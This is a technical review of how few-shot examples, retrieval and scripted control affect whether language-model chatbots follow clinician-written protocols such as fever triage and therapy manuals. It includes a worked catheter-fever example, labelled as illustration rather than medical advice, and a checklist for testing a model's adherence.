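# Making a language model follow a clinician-written protocol with few-shot examples and retrieval, and what this does and does not guarantee

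## Clinical protocols, few-shot prompting and retrieval

A clinical protocol is a set of written instructions for an encounter with a patient. It specifies the steps, their order, the rules for branching, the thresholds, and, where it matters, the wording. Nurses use protocols to sort callers by urgency, therapists use them to deliver a treatment phase by phase, and developers are now trying to make large language models follow them. A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers usually leave the model unchanged and put the protocol in the prompt (the text the model receives before it answers), along with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting) and passages that a search program finds in the clinicians' documents (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).

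### What a protocol contains

Health services use the word "protocol" loosely. Kredo, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to clinical practice guidelines*, found no common agreement on what separates a guideline, a protocol and a care pathway. Their working definition of a protocol is a set of explicit rules for carrying out a particular process without error. *Protocol for a scoping review on the development of policy* makes a similar distinction in emergency medicine, where a guideline gives advice and a protocol gives the exact method step by step. If clinicians also write out the exact words to say, the result is a script.

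Telephone triage guides are simple examples of clinical protocols. *Remote Symptom Practice Guides for Adults on Cancer Treatments* (Stacey, 2024) contains eighteen guides for Canadian nurses who take calls from patients at home. The guide for fever with neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, is a decision tree laid out as a table. The nurse goes down a list of questions, most answers fall in a green, yellow or red column, and the most severe colour determines what the nurse does next. An oral temperature of 38.0 °C or more for less than an hour is yellow, so the nurse reviews self-care and asks the patient to report back if the temperature is still that high after an hour. Once it has lasted an hour, it is red, and the nurse refers the patient for medical attention immediately. The medicine review, self-care advice (fluids, a soft toothbrush, a daily shower)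 and written plan come only after this assessment.

Competitive Memory Training (COMET) is a cognitive behavioural treatment for negative self-evaluation. *Balancing Personalization and Protocol Fidelity*, an April 2026 position paper by Devilee, Yu and colleagues, describes its seven phases. The patient first names the negative beliefs, then builds a positive self-image from memories, strengthens it with imagery and music, and anchors it in posture and facial expression. The therapist pairs that image with situations that trigger insecurity only in the fifth phase. Attention training and practice in daily life follow. Patients progress by meeting criteria for each phase, so two patients may reach phase five at different times. Other therapy manuals follow a fixed schedule. Problem Management Plus, described in *Lay-therapist-delivered, low-intensity, psychosocial intervention for refugees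 and asylum seekers (PROSPER)*, has five weekly sessions, and each of the first four introduces one strategy.

Practice guidelines give less direct guidance for a conversation with a patient. Kredo and colleagues quote the Institute of Medicine's 2011 definition of them as statements with recommendations, informed by a systematic review of the evidence and a weighing of benefits and harms. Stacey's fever guide contains one such recommendation, that antibiotic treatment should begin within one hour of the patient's arrival. This includes a condition, an action and a time limit, but not which question to ask first or what to do when the patient does not know her neutrophil count. Stacey's team built its first thirteen guides from existing guidelines, a median of three for each, and added the questions and their order itself.

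A patient on chemotherapy who has had a temperature of 38.4 °C for two hours might write to ask whether she may take a shower. "Yes, daily if you can" is sound advice from the right guide, but it is dangerous as a reply to her because it belongs to a step she should not have reached. Since the worst colour decides the triage, one red answer settles it, but a green result requires every question. Omitting a single question can therefore turn red into green without leaving any visible error in the text. Thresholds also differ between guides. In the same booklet's guide for dry mouth, a fever above 38 °C is red with no minimum duration, so a patient who has had a temperature of 38.5 °C for twenty minutes is yellow under the first guide and red under the one for dry mouth.

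In therapy, the equivalent danger is starting exposure too early. Devilee and colleagues turn COMET into chatbot rules that bar reframing and challenge from the first phase and add stop rules to the fifth in case distress escalates. Questionnaires leave even less room for variation. Researchers tested the PHQ-9, a standard depression screen, with fixed wording, order and response format. In *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) point out that a model that paraphrases or reorders the items may change how people answer. They would treat such scores as provisional until someone has shown that the two versions are equivalent.

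Stacey's guides are for trained nurses to use with their own judgement and are "not meant to be prescriptive". The fever guide has the nurse ask whether the patient has taken paracetamol or ibuprofen, how much and when, but it assigns no colour to the answer, so the nurse must judge whether the medicine could be hiding a fever. Anyone who gives the same guide to a chatbot has to decide what replaces that judgement.

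Adherence is the degree to which the model does what the protocol prescribes and avoids what it forbids. The term comes from psychotherapy research. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* reports that Perepletchikova, Treat and Kazdin defined it in the same two parts for human therapists. Fidelity is a broader term for delivering an intervention as its designers intended, and it covers both adherence and competence, or skill. In *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, Fairburn and Cooper (2011) compare adherence to choosing the right operation and competence to performing it well. They add that neither is worth much alone, since a therapist can use the right procedures badly or be skilled at the wrong ones.

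Even following a protocol exactly does not guarantee that patients benefit. *The D*Phase-study* cites a meta-analysis across many mental disorders in which therapists' adherence and competence generally had no significant effect on outcome, although competence had a modest effect in studies of depression. This finding concerns human therapists and talking treatments, so it is no reason for a triage service to leave out the temperature question.

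### Scripted chatbots and language models

For decades, a developer who wanted a chatbot to follow a protocol wrote the protocol as a program. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* traces this approach from ELIZA in 1966 through later chatbots that ran on prewritten scripts and if-then rules. Such a system matches keywords in the patient's message and returns a stored reply. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* describes how it fails when the message is ambiguous or phrased in a way nobody foresaw. Its replies are also stiff and repetitive. But a rule-based chatbot can say only what someone wrote, so a clinician can read every reply before any patient does.

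Even so, the market has moved away from this design. Golden and Aboujaoude note that Woebot, which many regard as the first therapy chatbot, shut its app in 2025, and that Wysa, once rule-based, now places generative AI inside a deterministic framework.

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2024) measured what is lost in this exchange. Fifteen people with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote scripts totalling more than 1,800 utterances on 26 topics to encourage physical activity. Forty-three participants then talked to four chatbots. The first was rule-based and replayed the scripts. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-4o: one with only a role and a topic in its prompt, one with further training on the scripts, and one with the script's permitted branches in its prompt at every turn.

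| Chatbot | Expert questions asked | Topics completed | Empathy (1–5) | Perceived adherence to motivational interviewing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 98.8% | 100% | 2.53 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, topic only | 12.6% | 85.7% | 2.99 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o, trained on scripts | 70.2% | 71.4% | 2.94 | 3.31 |
| GPT-4o, script branches in prompt | 96.4% | 97.6% | 3.07 | 3.74 |

Given only a topic, GPT-4o asked about one in eight of the experts' questions, yet participants found it significantly more empathic than the rule-based chatbot. They also gave the two chatbots the same score for adherence to motivational interviewing, the counselling method behind many of the scripts (last column), although the rule-based chatbot had asked nearly all the questions. The questionnaire covered things like whether the chatbot had helped them talk about change and feel hopeful. Someone who has never seen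 the script cannot notice a missing question, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a chatbot followed its protocol.

The 96.4% in the bottom row needs careful interpretation because program code stepped through the script and offered the model only the valid next moves. This constrains the model much more than placing examples or retrieved passages in a prompt.

### The reply as a draw from a distribution

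A language model does not look its reply up. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. With *y* for the whole reply, this is

*y* ~ *p*(*y* | instructions, examples, passages, conversation so far)

The bar reads "given". To its right stands everything in the prompt: the developer's standing instructions, any worked examples, any retrieved passages, and the exchange up to that moment. The function *p* is the model itself, with the numerical weights that training has fixed. If *c* stands for all that is right of the bar, the probability of a reply of *n* tokens is a product:

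*p*(*y* | *c*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *c*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*yₙ* | *c*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁)

Each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next. Once a reply has opened by approving the shower, a referral is less likely. The conversation also grows with every turn, so the model never has exactly the same context twice in one encounter.

Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. *Entry-level guide to the use of large language models for medical research*, a tutorial by Jin, Wan and colleagues that covers models up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3, recommends starting at zero, where the software always takes the likeliest token and the output becomes reproducible. Reproducible output can still be wrong. If shower advice is the likeliest reply to the woman with the fever, she will get it every time, and a patient who words the same question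 differently may get something else. At ordinary settings, a standard model gives every token some probability above zero, so the text in the prompt can make a forbidden reply very rare but cannot by itself make it impossible.

In-context learning changes a model's behaviour through the contents of the prompt, without changing its weights. Few-shot examples work this way, each pairing an input with the output the developer wants. Jin and colleagues advise starting with no examples and adding them to improve performance or cover awkward cases. For the fever guide, one example might pair a message that mentions 38.4 °C since lunchtime but asks about something harmless with a reply that sets the question aside and refers the patient at once. Such an example shows the model behaviour that would be tedious to describe in rules. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes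 a customer-facing agent given a strict written procedure, with a risk level for its steps, and recommends examples partly to enforce the habit of asking follow-up questions.

RAG changes a different part of the prompt. A search program compares the patient's message with stored passages, ranks them by relatedness, and adds the best matches to the prompt. Jin and colleagues expect this to reduce invented content and make up for outdated knowledge in the model. It can also put a protocol's exact threshold in the prompt when it is relevant. But related text may not be the text for the current step. If that step requires the row on temperature and the patient asks about showering, the search is likely to return the line on daily showers instead. A model that repeats that line accurately will then give the wrong reply.

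One way to avoid this is to limit what retrieval is used for. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a system built on the American Medical Association's self-triage flowcharts, in which one agent handles retrieval and two others handle the decisions and the conversation.

Fine-tuning trains the weights further, which replaces *p* with a new function *p*′ and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. Jin and colleagues would consider it when prompting has fallen short, when plenty of good training data exists, or when the working prompt has grown too long to afford. The reply is still a random draw, now from *p*′. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the fine-tuned GPT-4o asked 70.2% of the experts' questions, well below the version with the script branches in its prompt. A fine-tuned model is also harder to revise. When a clinic changes a threshold, it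 can edit a prompt or a stored passage in minutes, but it would have to train and test a fine-tuned model again.

### Content, step and manner

A developer may want a reply to have correct content, take the right step at the right time, and have a suitable manner, but in practice a reply can meet some of these aims and miss others. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, drew 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and generated a conversation around each. In one task, the model had to identify the recommendation being applied in the conversation. In the other, it had to continue the conversation, and a second model judged whether the continuation followed the recommendation.

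Meta's Llama 3 8B, from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, both recognised the content 79% of the time, but Llama 3 followed the recommendation in 22% of conversations and GPT-5 in 63%. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest recognition rate of the eight models, at 90%, but followed the recommendation only half the time. All eight models are now old, so these percentages should not be read as describing current systems. The conversations were also synthetic, and each tested one recommendation rather than a sequence of steps. The comparison between Llama 3 and GPT-5 should remain relevant after these models are replaced, because it shows that two models can recognise guidelines equally often yet differ about threefold in how often they follow them.

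Manner can vary just as easily without content or step, as the participants who talked to GPT-4o without a script showed. Devilee and colleagues warn that fluent, kind replies can make a model seem therapeutically adequate while its departures from the protocol accumulate from turn to turn. They argue that prompts and retrieval influence a model but do not guarantee what it does, and that program code outside the model should control the order of phases. They ran no experiment. The lack of a guarantee follows from the way a model produces text, but it leaves open how much a good prompt can improve the odds that the model follows the protocol. The size of that effect matters to a clinic, because one failure in ten conversations is far worse than one in a hundred thousand. The question is whether worked examples and retrieved passages make the right content, step or manner more likely, by how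 much, and whether they guarantee any of the three.

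## Turning the protocol into steps, branches and testable requirements

Clinicians usually write protocols for colleagues, who can read across a table, fill in what the text leaves out and notice when a patient does not fit the protocol. A language model may not do any of this reliably, and a tester needs a definite list of things to check. The protocol therefore needs rewriting before anyone chooses examples or sets up retrieval.

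### Tables and flowcharts as text

*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic, Giuffrè and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a guideline's layout affects the accuracy of a model's answers. The study used European recommendations on hepatitis C and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023. Two hepatologists wrote twenty questions: ten on the main text, five on the tables and five clinical cases. The model answered each question five times per condition, and the hepatologists accepted only completely accurate answers.

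| Guideline in the prompt | All questions | Text | Tables | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% | 28% | 20% |
| Raw text from the PDF | 67% | 86% | 44% | 52% |
| Cleaned text, tables as data files | 78% | 90% | 60% | 72% |
| Uniform headings, tables as lists | 90% | 90% | 96% | 84% |
| The same, plus instructions for reading it | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |

Uniform headings and lists raised the total from 78 to 90 correct answers out of 100. Nine of the twelve extra correct answers were to table questions and three were to clinical cases, while the score on text questions did not change. This is probably because a number in a table can't be understood without its row and column headings, and a list repeats those headings beside the number. For example, one cell of Stacey's fever guide would become "Temperature of 38.0 °C or more for an hour or longer: red, refer for medical attention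 immediately."

The table scores are based on only five questions, and the people who wrote the questions also graded the answers. The study measured only the content of the answers, not whether the model took steps in the right order. GPT-4 Turbo was poor at reading images and extracted the right information from the guideline's tables only 16% of the time. Newer models read tables and diagrams better, so the gain from conversion may now be smaller. But a plain list is still useful because a clinician can proofread it line by line.

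### Splitting prose into decisions

*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt to turn guidelines into decision trees, and the prompt's rules are useful for this step. Each decision point must test one variable or threshold that can be observed in the patient, such as a symptom or a laboratory value, and not a clinical conclusion. "Is there discharge at the catheter site?" is acceptable, but "Is the site infected?" is not, because answering it requires the judgement that the tree is supposed to replace. Each decision point also links to the guideline text behind it, so a clinic can find what to change when the guideline changes.

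*MedGuideX* (2026) describes a similar process. A model extracts the population, condition, action and exceptions from each recommendation, builds a tree, and compiles it into a small program. The process discards any recommendation that does not fit the form "if this condition, then this action". That is reasonable for a research dataset, but a clinic may need some of the discarded recommendations. For example, Devilee and colleagues tell their therapy chatbot to "monitor distress" while a patient strengthens a positive self-image. A tester cannot check this until a clinician has said what counts as distress and what the chatbot should do about it. The clinician might have the chatbot ask the patient to rate their distress from 0 to 10 after each exercise, and stop if the rating reaches 8.

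Models can draft these trees, but they tend to lose small, important words. In *CPGPrompt* (2026), Deng, Martin and colleagues had a model convert guidelines on headache, back pain and prostate cancer into trees, then checked each tree by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient had to meet, as in "at least two of three", and handled time limits less precisely than symptoms.

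Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, found similar errors with a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They used it to convert British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into formal rules. The most common error was leaving a detail, such as the word "urgent", out of an otherwise plausible rule. The model also consistently mishandled an instruction to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, because it did not represent the drainage as a separate action. It rarely invented content. On average, three clinicians rated about 55% of the lung cancer translations as correct.

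A rule that has dropped the word "urgent" still reads well, so a clinician who sees only the rule may approve it. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by showing their reviewers the original sentence, the formal rule and a plain-English version together. A clinic can do the same without formal language by putting each rewritten step beside the passage it came from.

Test cases should come from the original document too. Deng and colleagues generated their test patients from the finished trees, so a mistake in a tree could have passed into the test cases, although clinicians did review a sample of them. With GPT-4o answering the questions at each decision point, the system missed none of the patients who needed a referral. But for headache, its precision of 82% implies that it also referred about 21 of the 30 patients who did not need one. Referring everyone would have given a precision of 77%.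 The system often mishandled negative findings such as "denies neurological deficits". A checklist that covers only missed referrals would not catch unnecessary ones.

### A worked example: feeling hot with a catheter at home

The following protocol is an illustration, not medical advice. It begins when a patient with a catheter at home reports feeling hot. This opening comes from a yes/no tree that two nurses wrote for a catheter chatbot, which Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability*.

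1. Ask for the temperature.
2. If it is above 38 °C, direct the patient to immediate medical attention and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask about chills, redness and discharge.
4. If any answer is yes, tell the patient to call the clinic the same day.
5. Otherwise, explain what to monitor and when to call.

A nurse could use this as written, but it doesn't cover a patient who has no thermometer or who says she "might" have chills. Gupta and colleagues found the same problem in their formal rules, which treat any fact missing from the record as false. They conclude that a practical system must distinguish a symptom the patient has denied from one that is absent from the record and one that is unknown. In the fever protocol, treating an unanswered question about discharge as a "no" could send a patient with an infected catheter to step 5.

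Clinicians have to settle such cases, since a developer who fills the gaps is making clinical decisions. For the illustration, suppose they decide as follows:

- A reading of exactly 38.0 °C goes to step 3. (Stacey's guide would count it as a fever.)
- A patient who cannot take her temperature goes straight to step 4.
- The assistant asks all three questions in step 3 even if the first answer is yes, because the clinic will want to know.
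- Any answer other than a clear no counts as a yes.
- "Stop" means no more assessment questions and no self-care advice. The assistant may still repeat the direction or help the patient act on it.

They also need to mark how much freedom the model has over the wording. The direction in step 2 should be fixed word for word, because "see a doctor soon" loses the urgency, as Gupta and colleagues' faulty rules did. The model can phrase the questions in step 3 to suit the patient, as long as it asks about all three signs and makes clear that redness and discharge refer to the catheter site. It can also acknowledge, in its own words, that the patient is worried. A validated questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 would need fixed wording throughout.

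Each requirement then becomes a question that a tester can answer from the transcript, with "yes" as a pass.

| No. | Applies when | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | Did the assistant ask for the temperature, unless the patient had already given it, before any other question or advice? |
| 2 | Above 38 °C | Did its next reply direct the patient to immediate medical attention? |
| 3 | Above 38 °C | Did it avoid further assessment questions and self-care advice? |
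| 4 | 38 °C or below | Did it ask about chills? |
| 5 | 38 °C or below | Did it ask about redness at the catheter site? |
| 6 | 38 °C or below | Did it ask about discharge at the catheter site? |
| 7 | 38 °C or below | Did it wait for all three answers before saying what to do? |
| 8 | Any answer other than a clear no, or no temperature available | Did it tell the patient to call the clinic the same day? |
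| 9 | Three clear noes | Did it explain what to monitor? |
| 10 | Three clear noes | Did it explain when to call? |
| 11 | Always | Did it avoid giving directions that belong to another branch? |

Suppose a patient reports 38.6 °C and the assistant replies that this is a fever and asks whether she has chills. This reply fails tests 2 and 3, even though the question sounds sensible. Test 11 catches the over-referral that Deng and colleagues found, such as sending a patient to hospital when she has a normal temperature and no other signs.

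The "applies when" column determines which conversations count when scoring each test. If 10 of 100 patients have a temperature above 38 °C and the assistant fails to direct two of them to immediate care, it has failed test 2 in 20% of the relevant conversations, not 2%.

The protocol is also small enough for a tester to try every route, though not every way patients might word their answers. Each of the three questions in step 3 can be answered yes, no or unsure, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations, only one of which leads to step 5. A high temperature and a missing temperature add one route each, for a total of 29.

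### How much clinicians need to write

The fever protocol fits on a page, but a counselling script can run to thousands of lines. The physical activity scripts by Sun and colleagues contained 1,876 utterances. The team then tested whether a model could work with less scripted content, using a method called Script-Strategy Aligned Generation.

Here the experts supply only the topics, the key questions and some optional advice. At each turn, GPT-4o chooses whether to ask a question, give advice, or reflect back what the person has said. A second call to the model then writes the reply. Questions and advice must paraphrase the experts' lines, but the model composes reflections freely. This method needed 501 questions and 203 pieces of advice from the experts, or 37.5% of the full script. The share ranged from 22% for the topic of supportive social environments to 56% for the mindfulness follow-up.

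The choice of strategy is a weak point. When Sun and colleagues tested this step on existing counselling transcripts, GPT-4 matched the human-labelled strategy 50% of the time on one dataset and 34% on another. They say several strategies may suit the same moment. That explanation is fair for a counselling conversation, but it would not be acceptable at step 2 of the fever protocol.

Sun and colleagues compared the partial and full scripts in a ten-day field study with 21 people. Everyone used the rule-based chatbot for five days and a GPT-4o chatbot for the other five, with full scripts for one group and partial scripts for the other. The researchers call the two versions comparable. Perceived adherence to motivational interviewing averaged 3.83 out of 5 with full scripts and 3.90 with partial scripts (*p* = 0.73), and empathy averaged 3.54 and 3.70 (*p* = 0.63).

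With so few people, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two chatbots perform equally well. The comparison is between two groups, so if they were about equal in size, each had ten or eleven people. The standard deviations for perceived adherence were 0.52 and 0.56. Treating each person as one observation, the standard error of the difference is roughly

√(0.52²/10 + 0.56²/11) ≈ 0.24

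and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.42 to +0.56 points around the observed difference of 0.07. In the same study, the full-script chatbot beat the rule-based one by 0.45 points. The data are therefore compatible with the partial script losing nearly all of that advantage, and also with it doing better than the full script. For empathy, the interval is wider still, from about −0.7 to +1.0.

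By the same rough method, groups of this size would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.7 points. To show that the two versions are equivalent, the team would have had to choose in advance the largest difference they would ignore. For a limit of 0.3 points, they would have needed about 56 people in each group.

The ratings also don't measure adherence as the fever checklist does. Sun and colleagues did not report how many of the experts' questions each chatbot asked, although they had in their earlier experiment, so the partial-script chatbot may have skipped some without its users noticing. They also did not measure how long the experts spent writing. Dropping 62.5% of the lines may save much less than 62.5% of the work if the remaining questions are the hardest part to write.

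Partial scripting is still sensible for counselling, where much of the conversation consists of reflections and an awkward one does little harm. It would save clinicians little work in the fever protocol, which consists almost entirely of questions and directions. Most of their effort there goes into deciding what happens when a patient has no thermometer or gives an unclear answer, and being able to write fluent replies does not qualify a model to make those decisions.

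## Writing and choosing the few-shot examples

A checklist defines a correct reply, and few-shot examples show the model what one looks like. The systematic review *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* found few-shot examples in 18 of 20 studies, but those studies did not systematically measure what any prompting technique contributed on its own. *Prompt design in large language model health coaching chatbots* (Incze, Khademioore and colleagues, 2026) found twelve studies of prompt design, only one of which tested few-shot examples. Most of the evidence on how examples work therefore comes from other tasks, such as listing genes, filling in nursing records and solving mathematics problems.

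### What a model picks up from examples

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intuitive explanation of why examples work. A trained model may already have the knowledge a task requires, but it has so many possible outputs that it can easily produce the wrong one. Examples raise the probability of outputs that resemble them. However, a reply can match an example's layout, tone or length without matching the clinical decision behind it.

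*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether worked examples improve a model's reasoning or just the format of its answers, using school mathematics problems and open models such as Qwen2.5. The models at first appeared to do better with eight worked solutions in the prompt. But the scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer, and models without examples often wrote the answer in a different format. After the researchers corrected the scoring, the models did best with no examples. The worked solutions had mainly affected how the models presented their answers. Some of the apparent benefit remained even when the researchers replaced the questions and solutions with "xxx" and kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is". Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B, did reason better with examples.

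Format and correctness can even move in opposite directions. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, gave models the symptoms of people with rare genetic diseases and asked for ten candidate genes as a comma-separated list. With a detailed prompt, GPT-3.5 used the required format 0.24% of the time without worked examples and 87.18% of the time with four. Its accuracy rose slightly, mainly because of the better formatting. GPT-4 almost always formatted ten-gene lists correctly without examples, and its accuracy fell when they were added. Results also varied more between repeated runs when the prompt contained examples.

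The jump from 0.24% to 87.18% exaggerates what examples can do, because the detailed prompt was an unusually poor starting point. With a shorter prompt and no worked examples, GPT-3.5 had averaged 63% compliance over several versions of the task. Adding a role and extra instructions had caused most of the low compliance. Both models are also old, and even GPT-4 listed the right gene for only about 14% of patients. The result is still a useful warning for a clinic, because a set of examples can make every reply look right while making wrong replies more common.

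Examples may also influence the kind of reply a model gives. General models often offer a therapy patient solutions when a therapist would ask a question. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote a prompt for GPT-4 with a therapist's role, an explanation of a questioning technique, example questions, and an instruction to reflect rather than solve. They gave the model patients' messages from real sessions and compared its replies with the human therapist's. The model gave the same kind of reply as the therapist 43.38% of the time, against 16.2% with a plain prompt. The example questions were one part of the prompt, so their share of the gain is unknown. GPT-4 also classified the therapists' and chatbots' replies, and some of those labels may be wrong.

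### Two fever examples and a case they get wrong

Suppose a developer writes two examples for the catheter protocol. In both, the patient has said she feels hot and the assistant has asked for her temperature.

| Example | Input | Reply to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| A | The patient reports 38.7 °C. | "Your temperature is above 38 °C. Please get immediate medical attention." |
| B | The patient reports 37.2 °C. | "Thank you for checking. Have you had any chills or shivering?" |

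Both replies follow the protocol. Suppose a patient then writes that she has no thermometer but is "burning up". Her words suggest a high fever, so a model that imitates example A will send her for immediate medical attention. A model that imitates example B will ask about chills, since she hasn't reported a temperature above 38 °C. The clinicians decided that a patient who cannot take her temperature should be told to call the clinic the same day, without further assessment questions. Imitating A and B, however carefully, will not produce that reply, because neither example contains the rule behind it.

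The examples also fit any cut-off between 37.2 °C and 38.7 °C equally well. Replacing them with examples at 38.0 °C and 38.1 °C would narrow the gap to a tenth of a degree, but a sentence stating that the cut-off is "above 38.0 °C" specifies it better. The same sentence can cover patients who report their temperature in Fahrenheit.

Prohibitions are harder still to convey by example, because an example can only show the prohibited thing not happening. Karim and Uzuner (2026), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026*, had models turn transcripts of nursing observations into structured records with 193 possible entries. Their best system used GPT-5.2 with thirty completed records in the prompt. On the test set, it still entered a "secondary diagnosis" 61 times and "patient identification" 26 times, while the human annotators had used each only three times. The information was often plausible, but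 the annotators had stricter rules about when to record it, and the model did not infer those rules from the thirty examples.

Example A has a similar weakness. It contains no self-care advice, but a model may not infer from this that self-care advice is forbidden after a high temperature. The prompt should therefore state rules, thresholds and prohibitions in words and use the examples to show how they apply.

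### Examples for problem-solving therapy

*Toward Large Language Models as a Therapeutic Tool* (Filienko, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the only study in Incze and colleagues' review that tested few-shot examples. The team wanted GPT-4 to deliver problem-solving therapy, a structured form of cognitive behavioural therapy, to people caring for a sick relative. In early tests the model was sometimes incoherent over a full session, so the team concentrated on assessing the caregiver's symptoms and setting goals, the two steps that were hardest to control.

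They built their prompts from four parts:

- The baseline gave the model its role and told it to suggest two personalised goals when the caregiver asked for them.
- The criteria listed five things to assess: the symptom, how often it occurs, where and when, how severe it is, and what the caregiver has already tried.
- The examples were nine therapy excerpts, six of them single exchanges and three longer dialogues.
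- The chain-of-thought instruction told the model to think about the user's input step by step.

Three team members with experience of family caregivers played four fictional caregivers and talked to seven versions of the chatbot, in 28 conversations. The two versions that had the criteria but no examples failed before the formal evaluation. In at least one conversation with each, the chatbot asked all five questions at once, then repeated the whole list when the caregiver answered one. The criteria specified what to find out but not how to pace the questions. An instruction to ask one question at a time might also have solved this, but the team did not test one.

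Seven clinicians (four nurses and three psychologists) then rated the other conversations without knowing which system produced them. They also rated four dialogues that the team adapted from its earlier rule-based chatbot. The scores below come from the later version of the study (Filienko 2025, in *From Therapy to Treatment*). The 2024 preprint had five raters and slightly different scores.

| Prompt | Symptom assessment (1–5) | Goal setting (1–5) | Exploring feelings (0–2) | Overall (1–5) |
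|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.15 | 4.00 | 1.50 | 3.68 |
| Baseline, examples | 4.68 | 4.74 | 1.39 | 4.36 |
| Baseline, criteria, examples | 4.75 | 4.46 | 1.21 | 3.82 |
| Baseline, criteria, examples, chain of thought | 4.80 | 4.25 | 1.32 | 3.82 |
| Baseline, examples, chain of thought | 3.70 | 3.86 | 1.35 | 3.61 |
| Rule-based dialogues | 4.62 | 3.59 | 0.77 | 3.19 |

Adding examples to the baseline raised scores for symptom assessment by about one and a half points and for goal setting by three quarters of a point. Filienko and colleagues suggest that much of good therapy is implicit, such as favoring advice a person can act on over general encouragement. This is hard to specify in a list but easy to show with examples. One well-rated reply suggested that the caregiver join an online support group within the next week and arrange a weekly check-in with a friend, while the rule-based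 dialogue offered journal writing or a breathing exercise.

The examples demonstrated symptom assessment, so the model probably didn't copy its goals from them. It may have carried over their specific, practical style into the goals. A fuller assessment may also have given it more information for setting goals, but this can't be the whole explanation, because adding the criteria produced slightly better assessments but worse goals.

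Chain of thought had mixed results. Without the criteria in the prompt, telling the model to think step by step lowered its score for symptom assessment from 4.68 to 3.70 and for goal setting from 4.74 to 3.86. With them, the goal setting score fell by only 0.21 and the symptom assessment score hardly changed. Filienko and colleagues conclude that chain of thought improved empathy, "especially exploration", but their scores only partly support this. Exploration rose from 1.21 to 1.32 in one comparison and fell from 1.39 to 1.35 in the other, and the plain baseline scored highest. The clinicians' scores for the other two aspects of empathy, emotional reactions and interpretations, changed by about a tenth of a point in both comparisons.

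The team suggests that the goals may have been poorer because "step by step" tends to appear in reflective writing rather than practical advice, an explanation they call reasonable but not strong. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) offers another. In its experiments, models generally did worse as the distance between the examples and the answer grew, and they improved substantially when the researchers moved the written reasoning in front of the examples. Those experiments used pattern-finding tasks rather than conversations, so it isn't clear that the same thing happened in the therapy study.

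The differences between versions also rest on only four conversations each. Seven clinicians rated every conversation, giving 28 ratings per version, but ratings of the same conversation are not independent tests of the chatbot. The fall from 4.68 to 3.70 could have come from two weak conversations that averaged 2.7. The benefit of examples over the baseline is more credible, since it appears in both therapy steps and is consistent with the early failure of the versions without examples. However, it was measured using GPT-4 and actors, and a later trial with real caregivers changed both the model and the prompt.

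### Copied details, stock phrases and order

A model may also imitate parts of an example that the developer didn't mean it to copy. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, which used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to develop a therapy robot. When they gave the model two or three sample conversations, it often repeated their language whatever the user was talking about. They dropped the examples, which also left more room in the prompt for the conversation. The comparison was informal, and the models could take in far less text than current ones. In an extreme case from Kim and colleagues' gene study, a version of Llama 2 that had not yet been trained for conversation always began its list with a gene from the prompt's example.

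In the fever protocol, a number copied from an example could be dangerous, while a copied phrase would only be irritating. If every example begins with "Thank you for checking", the patient may read it after each answer. The clinicians in Filienko and colleagues' study disliked similar repetition in the rule-based dialogues, which kept using "got it" and "glad" with people who were describing their distress. Developers who want varied replies have to vary the examples. The temperatures, openings and patients' ways of writing should differ, and only wording the clinicians have fixed, such as the direction to get immediate medical attention, should stay the same.

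The order of the examples can also matter. Cheng and colleagues cite several studies of earlier models that investigated the order, number and quality of examples. No order suits every model, and testing all of them soon becomes impractical because four examples have 24 possible orders, but nine have 362,880. A developer can run the checklist on a few versions of the prompt with the examples shuffled. If the pass rate changes noticeably, the model is relying on something other than the rules, and the instructions probably need more work.

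### Examples with reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out a chain of thought before answering. Wang, Liang and colleagues report in *From Harm to Help* (2025) that DeepSeek tested its reasoning model without examples because it was concerned that examples would harm performance, and that OpenAI advised against chain-of-thought prompts for its own.

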